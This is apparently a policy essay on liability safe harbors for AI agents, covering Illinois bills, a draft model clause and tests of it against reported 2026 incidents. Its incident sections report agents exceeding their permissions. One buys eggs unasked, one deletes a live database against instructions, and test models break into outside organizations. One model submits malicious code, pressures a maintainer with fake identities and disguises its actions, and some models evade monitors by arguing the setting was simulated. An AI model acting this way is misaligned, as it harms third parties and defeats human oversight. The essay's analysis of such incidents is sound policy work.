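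Anthropic opposed the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, said it imposed "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection from liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on a company's state of mind. Requiring victims to show recklessness would therefore give developers of potentially catastrophic systems more protection than companies in other dangerous industries usually get.

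Cunningham soon wrote that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a rival bill, said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

OpenAI changed its position in mid-May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, but that the company had been silent on the safe harbor and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework."

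That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The safety protocol and the report were only conditions of the shield, with no separate penalties for skipping them, so without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing. Cunningham had also described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. In OpenAI's favor, the company had said in April that it wanted state frameworks with penalties like those in California and New York. SB 3444 never left committee. The last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page is the bill's return to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22.

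OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 instead, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no safe harbor. A large developer that skips an audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators added a clause clarifying that the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue. But another clause preserves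 all existing rights and remedies, so an injured person can still bring a negligence claim and could offer an unfavorable audit report as evidence.

Those existing claims matter because the law's penalties are small compared with the harms it addresses. A $3 million penalty is 0.3% of $1 billion in damage. Like the FRONTIER Act, the law also covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to most of what agents do wrong.

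OpenAI still favors federal testing that prevents harm over "relying primarily on accountability afterward" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). But its next major policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory federal safety requirements without asking for protection from lawsuits in return. So a legislature may not have to offer immunity to get large developers to accept safety rules. Small companies building agents may see this differently, because they have less money for compliance or lawsuits.

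### Narrower forms of protection

Haykel describes three ways to limit a shield: confine it to one setting, as the RISE Act does; cap the damages; or block claims only from people who have a contract with the company. To compare how much injured parties could still recover under each, suppose the clinic's agent renews a prescription at the wrong dose. The patient loses $1 million, the clinic loses $200,000, and both could prove their cases against the developer.

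| Protection for the developer | Clinic recovers | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Immunity when professionals use the product | $0 | $0 |
| Cap of $250,000 per claimant | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Immunity from contracting parties only | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Limiting protection to one field leaves the law unchanged elsewhere, so the same developer would still be fully liable if its agent ruined a customer's vacation booking. It also lets a legislature see what happens in that field before extending protection to others. But the losses from this experiment fall entirely on the people injured there, so legislators should choose a field where someone else can compensate them, such as a professional with malpractice insurance.

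A cap preserves everyone's right to sue and lets the developer know the most it could owe. Once damages reach the cap, a worse accident costs the developer nothing more, so Haykel's argument that the developer would still face a risk proportional to the harm holds only up to that point. The cap also reduces recovery most for the people with the largest losses. In the example, the patient recovers a quarter of their losses while the clinic recovers everything. A drafter could reduce the unfairness by capping only damages for pain and suffering, as California does in malpractice cases, and leaving those for medical bills and lost income uncapped.

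Blocking claims only from contracting parties protects bystanders, who never agreed to the risk. It also fits how markets work, since a clinic can demand a safer agent or switch suppliers, but its patients usually don't know which agent it uses. This is the best of the three options for businesses, but it is much weaker for consumers, because someone who clicks "I agree" hasn't negotiated anything. Fowler would lose his claim over the eggs, while a shop whose website an agent had flooded would keep its claim. A drafter should therefore block claims only from business customers, and state that a customer's employees, patients and family members are not contracting parties.

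This narrower protection may not attract many companies, since their terms of service can already limit what business customers recover. If so, the drafter could also cap consumers' claims, but no lower than needed to get companies to join.

### Which claims to exclude

The RISE Act and SB 3444 both deny protection to reckless developers, but most careless companies aren't reckless, so a safe harbor for agents needs a longer list of exclusions.

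The safe harbor should not cover death or serious physical injury. Victims already have their strongest claims in these cases, so companies have more reason to be careful even without a safe harbor, and a drafting mistake would do the most harm. The safe harbor should also exclude claims by bystanders and, as in Utah's data-breach law, harm from a problem that the company knew about and didn't fix in time. A company shouldn't be able to keep its protection by publishing a warning while leaving the fault in place.

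The protection should match the conditions. If a company qualifies by enforcing spending limits, that is a reason to protect it from some claims over payments, but not from a claim that its agent sent defamatory emails. Ohio's HB 628 similarly limits its presumption to the risks that the verifier assessed.

Courts should also keep the power to order a company to stop. The RISE Act grants immunity from "civil liability" without stating whether a court could still order a developer to withdraw a dangerous product. Section 512 of the Copyright Act expressly allows some orders of this kind, and drafters can copy that approach.

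### Who has to prove what

Neither bill says who has the burden of proof. Courts normally expect a party that claims a special protection to prove the facts behind it, so a developer would probably have to show that it had published the documents. It is less clear who would have to prove whether the developer was reckless. SB 3444 made the absence of recklessness a condition of protection, which suggests that the developer would have had to prove it was not reckless. The RISE Act deals with recklessness in a separate subsection, so a court might require the plaintiff to prove it.

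The company should have to prove that it met the conditions, because it has the logs, test results and certificates. It is reasonable to ask the plaintiff to prove an exclusion such as recklessness, but only after the plaintiff has seen the relevant internal records. Without Cox's emails, BMG would have had trouble showing that Cox's repeat-infringer policy was a sham. To keep costs down, the judge could decide first whether the company met the conditions, and allow a wider search of its records only if the plaintiff gives specific reasons to suspect that an exclusion applies.

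Haykel suggests a stronger rule for AI cases generally. If a plaintiff showed that an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practices had caused the injury, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could rebut this by proving that it had complied with applicable standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. The argument is that developers control the design and can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

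Haykel's rule would work well alongside a safe harbor because it would give companies more to gain by joining. A company that skipped widely accepted practices would be in a worse position than it is now. In copyright, by contrast, an internet provider that fails to qualify for the safe harbor may still face no liability after the Supreme Court's Cox ruling.

### When a broken condition should end protection

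Sometimes a company will break a condition but the breach causes no harm. The law could end protection after any breach, or only if the breach caused the victim's loss.

The RISE Act uses both. A developer that never published a model card has no immunity at all, even if no professional would have read it. But a developer that misses an update loses immunity only for harm the missing update caused. An injured patient would have to show that the doctor would have read the new warning and acted on it. If the doctor admits to never reading such documents, the developer keeps its immunity however late the update was. The bill is ambiguous, though, because it requires developers to "continuously" maintain their documents, and a plaintiff could argue that an out-of-date card breaks this condition outright.

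A causation test especially favors companies with poor records. If an agent's logs are missing, the victim can't show that the agent skipped an approval step, so the company benefits from its own failure to keep logs. Requiring the company to prove that its breach didn't cause the harm would remove this advantage.

| What happened | Any breach ends protection | Victim must prove the breach caused the loss | Company must prove it didn't |
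|---|---|---|---|
| A log digest went out a day late, and the agent later deleted files for an unrelated reason | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The spending limit was off, and the agent overspent | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The log is missing, and nobody can tell whether the agent asked for approval | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| The stop control was broken for months, but nobody tried to use it | Lost | Kept | Kept |

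In the first row, a strict rule is too harsh because the company would lose all the protection it had paid for over a late digest that had nothing to do with the deleted files. Companies that expect to lose protection over a trivial lapse may decide that joining isn't worth the money, and plaintiffs' lawyers would search for paperwork errors instead of asking what went wrong.

The choice affects safety. Suppose a required practice costs $80,000 a year and would prevent three of a company's ten yearly incidents, each of which costs a victim $50,000. Suppose also that compliance brings full immunity and that victims win every case the safe harbor doesn't block. If victims have to prove that the missing practice caused their loss, and only one of the three victims it would have protected can do so, the company skips the practice because paying $50,000 in damages costs less than complying.

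Now suppose the company has to prove that its breach made no difference, and can do so for five of the seven unrelated incidents. If it skipped the practice, it would pay $250,000 for the other five of its ten incidents, so it follows the practice. Under the strict rule, skipping the practice would cost $500,000. But if one late digest ended protection for the whole year, a company that followed the practice would still face claims over seven incidents, or $350,000.

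The best default is therefore to make the company prove that the breach didn't matter. This rule still protects the company in the last row of the table, which was seriously careless but lucky. A regulator should deal with that kind of breach through fines or suspension from the safe harbor. Falsifying a log or lying to a verifier should end protection whether or not it affected the victim, because no one can then trust the company's other evidence.

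### Correcting honest mistakes

A short period for correcting mistakes would encourage companies to look for them. SB 315 has a limited provision of this kind, which exempts a developer from penalties for a false statement about its safety practices if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The provision doesn't cover a late incident report or a missed audit.

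For agents, a company that finds its own lapse could keep its protection if it reports the lapse promptly and fixes it within a set time, perhaps 14 days for a gap in its records. A broken stop control would need a much shorter limit, or the company would have to pause the agent until the control worked. The period should start when the company finds the problem or should have found it, whichever comes first. Otherwise companies could gain time by not looking for problems, which is also the flaw in the RISE Act's update rule.

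Correcting a lapse should only keep a company from losing its protected status, not cancel the claims of people the lapse has already hurt. If a spending limit was off for three days and the agent overspent a customer's money on the second, restoring the limit on the third doesn't undo the customer's loss. The statute should also limit how often a company can use the correction period for the same kind of lapse, since Cox's policy failed largely because Cox kept giving subscribers another chance.

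### Insurance

Neither bill requires developers to carry insurance. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued that such a requirement would give insurers a reason to assess the risks accurately. It would also help people harmed by a small company's agents, because a startup with $1 million in assets can't pay for $10 million in damage, however strong the victims' claims.

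Requiring a company to carry insurance makes little sense if it has complete immunity, because the insurer would have almost nothing to pay. The requirement works much better when liability is capped at the amount of coverage, as under the SAFETY Act. Victims then know that the money exists, and the company knows that one accident won't bankrupt it. The required coverage, like the safety conditions, should depend on what the agent can do.

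Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear plant's own insurance pays first, and pools financed by nuclear companies pay once it runs out. PPC Land reports that insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil warns against copying only the financial part of this model. Nuclear plants also face detailed safety rules based on a fairly clear understanding of what prevents accidents, and nothing comparable exists for AI. He argues that if the government covered the largest AI losses without such rules, it would be giving up on reducing the risk.

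The practical obstacle is that insurers lack data on how often agents fail and how much the failures cost, so they can't price policies well. A safe harbor could begin with modest coverage requirements and make companies report confirmed incidents, so that insurers have better figures when the legislature reviews the law.

### When the law should expire

SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. It would have been hard to tell when that had happened, since a single federal reporting rule might count as an overlap. The protection could also have ended without warning, and the bill didn't specify whether a developer would stay protected for harm that had already occurred. The RISE Act has no expiry date.

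A fixed end date is clearer. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) contrasts this with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. The draft concerns which government makes the rules, not who pays for harm, but a fixed term would also suit a safe harbor. Agents change a lot in three years, and a much longer term would protect companies for practices that had become obsolete.

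If the legislature did nothing when a safe harbor expired, ordinary liability would return. Companies that wanted an extension would have to persuade legislators that the safe harbor had worked, which would give them a reason to publish good data on incidents. Protection should depend on the date of the harm, not the lawsuit. If a company's agent deletes a business's files in 2029, the law expires in 2030 and the business sues in 2031, the company should still have whatever protection it had earned in 2029. Otherwise companies would hesitate to pay for safety practices in the law's last year or two.

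### Having no safe harbor

A legislature can also require good practices without changing liability, as Illinois did with SB 315. This avoids the weakness Haykel finds in every voluntary scheme, that the companies most in need of supervision may not join. A careless or poorly funded developer can ignore the safe harbor and accept the risk of being sued. Haykel also questions whether the law should shield developers while nobody knows how to make their products reliable.

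Mandatory rules have drawbacks too. They need a regulator, and unless the legislature exempts small companies, they apply to some that a voluntary system would leave alone. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from a technology trade group, objected that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight", a phrase that is still in the enacted law. The objection would apply equally to a safe harbor that used the same words, but a company that doesn't understand a voluntary condition can decline it, which isn't an option with a legal duty.

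The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) went in the opposite direction from SB 3444, another Illinois bill. It set out product liability claims against AI developers for bad designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises. Where victims rarely win their cases today, a bill of this kind would do more for safety than a safe harbor.

It is better to offer no safe harbor for death, serious injury or mass harm. The case for some protection is stronger where losses are moderate, the required practices are easy to test, and companies are unsure how courts will treat them.

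### Paying victims without proof of fault

No-fault compensation would help many people whom lawsuits don't. Victims only have to show that a covered type of harm occurred, and a fund pays them according to a schedule. Haykel points to the federal vaccine program, which has paid more than $4 billion for injuries since the 1980s, and to the no-fault car insurance systems in 12 states.

This suits small losses from agents particularly well. Fowler, for example, might have filled in a short form. The cost could be low. Suppose agents make 100 million purchases a year, one in 10,000 goes wrong, and the average loss is $60. The fund would pay 10,000 claims, or $600,000. Administration at $10 per claim would bring the total to $700,000, or 0.7 cents per purchase.

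These figures are invented, and the lack of real ones is a serious problem because the fund could charge too little and run out of money, or charge too much and discourage useful services. Agents also do so many different things that data on shopping errors wouldn't help much in pricing damage to a hospital's records.

A flat fee would also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company that made ten times as many errors would pay the same amount per purchase as its competitors. And if membership were voluntary, the safest companies would leave. Suppose two companies make equal numbers of purchases and cause losses of 0.2 and 1 cent per purchase. A shared fee would be 0.6 cents, so the safer company would save money by leaving and paying its own claims, and the fund would then have to charge the other company 1 cent. Compulsory membership, with fees based on each company's own claims,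 would mostly fix both problems.

The fund would still need evidence. A user who regretted a purchase could claim that the agent had made it without permission, and only a log would show what the user had approved. Logging would therefore remain a condition of membership. If a company had no record of the approval, the fund could pay the claim and charge the company.

Haykel describes two ways to keep lawsuits alongside a compensation fund. Most no-fault car insurance systems allow people with severe injuries to sue. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay victims when the responsible company doesn't, and then tries to recover the money from it. He also suggests making immunity depend on both outside audits and membership in a compensation fund.

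For small financial losses, that combination is better than an ordinary safe harbor. The company would be free of lawsuits over those losses because its customers would have a quicker way to get paid, and a careless company would still pay higher fees. Haykel proposes starting with a pilot that covers unauthorized transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. The minimum should be low, perhaps $10, so that the fund covers losses like Fowler's. Claims above an upper limit, such as $5,000, would still go to court.

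## Testing a draft clause on real incidents

The illustrative clause below combines the drafting choices discussed so far. No legislature has proposed it, and a real statute would need definitions and more detail.

### The draft clause

*Model clause, first draft (illustration only)*

1. *Who can join.* A company that develops or deploys an AI agent may register the agent with the state. Each company is responsible for the conditions within its control.
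2. *Logs.* The company records the agent's instructions, model version, permissions, actions, approvals and blocked actions. It keeps this record for three years and sends a digest of it to an outside party every day.
3. *Approvals.* Software outside the model holds four kinds of action until the user approves: a payment above the user's limit (zero unless the user raises it), a binding agreement, a permanent deletion, and a public statement about a named person. The request states what will happen, who is affected and whether anyone can undo it.
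4. *Limits.* The agent has only the permissions its task needs. A stop control outside the model cuts off the agent and its sub-agents. The company tests whether the finished agent refuses to commit the crimes listed in this law.
5. *Notices.* When someone the agent has affected complains, the company blocks the disputed action within four hours and decides within 72 hours whether to do more. It tells the user why and rules on any appeal within two days.
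6. *Checks.* The state tests a copy of each agent. If the agent does high-risk work or can move other people's money, a verifier assigned by the state also examines it every year.
7. *Protection.* Business customers can't sue the company over financial losses or lost data. Consumers take losses of $10 to $5,000 to a compensation fund, which pays without proof of fault. Registered companies finance the fund, and those with more claims pay higher fees.
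8. *Exclusions.* Paragraph 7 doesn't affect claims over death or serious injury, claims by anyone who has no contract with the company, or claims over recklessness, fraud or a known fault that the company didn't fix in a reasonable time. Courts can still order the company to stop.
9. *Loss of protection.* The company must prove that it met the conditions. If it missed one, the business customer can sue, or the fund can recover its payment from the company, unless the company proves that the lapse made no difference. A company that reports its own lapse and fixes it within 14 days stays registered, but still owes the people already hurt. Falsifying a log or misleading a verifier ends all protection.
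10. *Expiry.* The law expires after three years but still covers harm that happened before then.

None of the companies in the following incidents had such a law to join. The test assumes that each had registered its agent.

### The egg purchase

Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. In under 10 minutes, it had bought a dozen and paid someone to deliver them, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page notes that he had requested only a price comparison. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, that it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and that stricter confirmation requirements were coming.

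OpenAI would not have met the condition in paragraph 3. It relied on training the model to ask before buying, but the clause requires separate software to hold the payment. Because the default limit is zero, this applies to every payment unless the limit is changed. If the clause had required approval only for payments above $50, OpenAI would have complied and the agent would still have bought Fowler's eggs without his approval.

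Under the clause, Fowler couldn't sue, but the fund would pay him and recover the money from OpenAI. In its quoted reply, OpenAI promises better safeguards but doesn't mention a refund. The fund would need a rule on whether to deduct the value of the eggs, since he received them.

Suppose Fowler had set a $50 limit for some other errand and the agent had then bought the eggs. OpenAI would have met every condition, and Fowler would still have lost $31.43 on something he hadn't asked for. The fund would pay him out of the companies' fees because it doesn't require proof of fault.

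### A database deleted in nine seconds

The startup PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of customer data.

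It is unclear how much data PocketOS lost for good. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data, but that fully reconstructing it would take weeks. Much of the public information comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who has an interest in where the blame falls.

According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked, but it ran one anyway. Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident in July 2025, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. A written instruction wouldn't satisfy paragraph 3 in either case, because nothing outside the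 model enforced it.

Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he faulted Railway for letting one call erase the data and backups without confirmation, storing both in the same place, and giving its access keys permissions broad enough to let the agent reach the live system from a test area.

Four companies were involved, and the clause treats each of them differently:

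- Cursor's developer missed the approval condition if its software let the deletion through, so it would lose its protection against PocketOS.
- PocketOS, as the deployer, probably missed the condition on permissions, although Railway's broad keys made that easy to do. The rental businesses could therefore sue PocketOS.
- Anthropic supplied the model through Cursor. If PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic covering that use, any claim it has against Anthropic is outside the safe harbor.
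- Railway neither developed nor deployed the agent, so the clause doesn't apply to it.

PocketOS would be paid only if it won an ordinary lawsuit, and a supplier's terms of service might limit the amount. The notice procedure would not help, because its deadline is four hours and the harm took nine seconds. An approval step could have prevented the deletion, but only if Cursor's software had recognized that the call would delete something. Yan's tests showed that such software misses some of the tools it should block. A confirmation request from Railway would have been more reliable, since Railway knew what the call would do.

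The result is worse if the deployer is careful. Suppose PocketOS had given the agent a key labeled for the test area only, switched on every approval step and passed its checks, but a hidden fault at Railway had still let the agent into the live database. PocketOS would keep its protection, so the rental businesses, as its business customers, couldn't sue it for 30 hours of lost bookings. They could try suing Cursor's developer or Railway, but would probably have to prove that a company they had never dealt with was careless.

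### A government test that reached a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that harm was avoided because people were vigilant.

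AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and ran them without cybersecurity filters, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

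The agent fell short of the clause because it didn't refuse to do something that would probably be a crime if a person did it. The logs and the ability to stop the agent worked much better. AISI ended every run within an hour of a security alert and could then review what each agent had done. But the alert came on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began.

The notice procedure would have failed. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent saw the challenge and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and the person complaining had no way of knowing that a British government body was running the test. A signed agent ID with a public address for complaints would have helped, but the ID has to come from software that the agent doesn't control, because an agent that invents identities can't be relied on to show its own.

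Later experiments also suggest that better instructions wouldn't have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, although when asked separately, it usually said that this would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs but failed in the other three.

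The maintainer has no contract with AISI and no relevant one with Anthropic, so the clause would not change any claim the maintainer has against either. The maintainer has little to claim, though, because courts rarely compensate people for time spent dealing with a failed attack. An American state would also have trouble applying its law to a British government body.

### Developers' tests that broke into other companies

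In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests.

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got onto the internet on their own to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) separately disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

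Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, confirms that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products and without the monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, though detecting an incident is easier when a monitor's designers already know what happened. One of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to the company that its security systems had also flagged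 suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that testing was allowed to continue each time.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. It then broke into the systems of three organizations. In one incident, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company, and used that company's credentials to get further in. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

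Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that in one of the first three, Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The change matters for liability because a bad connection points to careless testing, possibly by the contractor, while recklessness in the model points to a defect in the developer's own product.

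Meta's case also involved Irregular. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". A letter from Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta hasn't named the organization its model breached, so there is no public account of the damage.

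Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Center, told Scientific American that the tests failed in different ways but had in common that "they weren't being monitored". The draft clause has no rule about monitoring a test. Its approval step can't be applied to these tests because they had no user to ask.

The companies would have missed several conditions, but with no legal consequence, because all the victims were outsiders and the clause never blocked outsiders' claims. OpenAI could therefore keep its protection for a well-run shopping agent while testing a much more dangerous one without monitoring. The outsiders would still have to rely on ordinary law, which is unsettled. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that it is unclear whether the law would treat the agents as an extension of OpenAI. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains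 IP rules built around human conduct*, raises a similar question about liability for the code and data the agents took.

Hugging Face has gone to OpenAI directly rather than relying on the courts. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full record of what the agents did and to commit a large amount of computing power to building defenses, according to TechSpot. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts the amount at $100 million. In its two statements, OpenAI describes helping with Hugging Face's investigation and giving the company access to its security program, but doesn't mention any payment.

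The table shows what the first draft would have done in each case.

| Incident | Main condition missed | Who is protected | Is the victim paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Approval enforced outside the model | OpenAI can't be sued but repays the fund | Yes, $31.43 |
| PocketOS | Approval before deletion; narrow permissions | Probably nobody | Only by winning an ordinary lawsuit |
| AISI test | Refusal of criminal acts | Nobody; the maintainer is an outsider | No, and the loss was mostly time |
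| Developers' tests | Refusal and narrow permissions | Nobody; the victims are outsiders | Only by winning an ordinary lawsuit |

The only victim sure of being paid is the one who lost $31.43.

### One revision

Three new paragraphs would deal with most of these failures.

*Additions to the model clause (illustration only)*

11. *Outsiders.* Any company that builds or runs an AI agent, registered or not, must pay for the direct financial losses the agent causes to people who have no contract with the company. It pays up to $1 million per victim without proof of carelessness, and must carry insurance for this. Victims can sue for the rest under ordinary law. The duty covers the company's tests, including those a contractor runs for it.
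12. *Tests.* A registered company monitors its tests while they run, using a system that can block actions, and allows internet access only where a test needs it. It tells victims within two business days of when it found the breach or should have found it.
13. *Deletions.* A registered company's agent can't permanently delete data unless a copy that the agent can't reach survives for seven days.

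Under paragraph 11, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face its repair costs up to $1 million, whatever safeguards had been on. The organizations that Claude broke into would recover their costs on the same basis. The rental businesses would be outsiders to Cursor's developer, so they could recover their lost bookings from that company even if it and PocketOS had both met every condition. Paragraph 11 exempts a model supplier that neither builds nor runs the agent, because Anthropic might otherwise refuse to give an independent tester such as AISI a model without its filters.

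Paragraph 12 requires a monitor that can block actions because reading a model's reasoning afterward isn't enough. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that could block actions live caught the behavior reliably. The ones that reviewed the reasoning later missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The deadline for telling victims also fills a gap in US law. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, while the EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious ones to regulators, or two days for the most severe.

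Paragraph 13 makes many otherwise permanent deletions reversible. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a copy of a 1,000-gigabyte database for a week costs less than $5. The agent couldn't have destroyed PocketOS's last backup under this rule, though PocketOS might still have been offline for hours. The rule doesn't help with a completed bank transfer or with private data that an agent has already published.

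The revision's largest cost is paying outsiders for their losses. Suppose a startup's agent causes two incidents a year, each costing outsiders $40,000, and that under ordinary law they recover $20,000 of the $80,000 total. Under paragraph 11, the startup would pay the full $80,000. Suppose also that the original conditions cost the startup $100,000 a year, monitored tests and spare copies cost another $20,000, and protection from business customers' claims is worth $150,000. The table compares the revised clause with a version that makes only registered companies pay outsiders.

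| Yearly effect of joining | First draft | Only registered companies pay outsiders | Every company pays outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims avoided | +$150,000 | +$150,000 | +$150,000 |
| Original conditions | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Monitored tests and copies | $0 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Extra payments to outsiders | $0 | −$60,000 | $0 |
| Net gain from joining | +$50,000 | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |

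Paragraph 11 applies to every company because, if only registered companies had to pay, the startup would stay out and outsiders would be back to recovering $20,000. Joining is still worthwhile, since staying out doesn't avoid the $60,000. But the startup is $60,000 a year worse off either way, and some small companies would raise their prices or close. Insurance would probably cost more than the expected $80,000, because insurers have so little data on agents. The clause would also be harder to pass, because it is no longer a purely voluntary exchange.

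Careful companies would sometimes pay for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented, and business customers would still bear some losses. If Cursor's developer had met every condition, PocketOS couldn't recover anything from it, although PocketOS could have negotiated its contract or chosen another agent.

The revision could also discourage useful testing. Developers and AISI switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do before other people had access. A company that must pay for every escape might run fewer tests, or restrict them so much that they miss dangerous abilities. The $1 million limit reduces that risk when a test harms one organization, but it applies to each victim, so a test that damaged 50 organizations could still cost $50 million.
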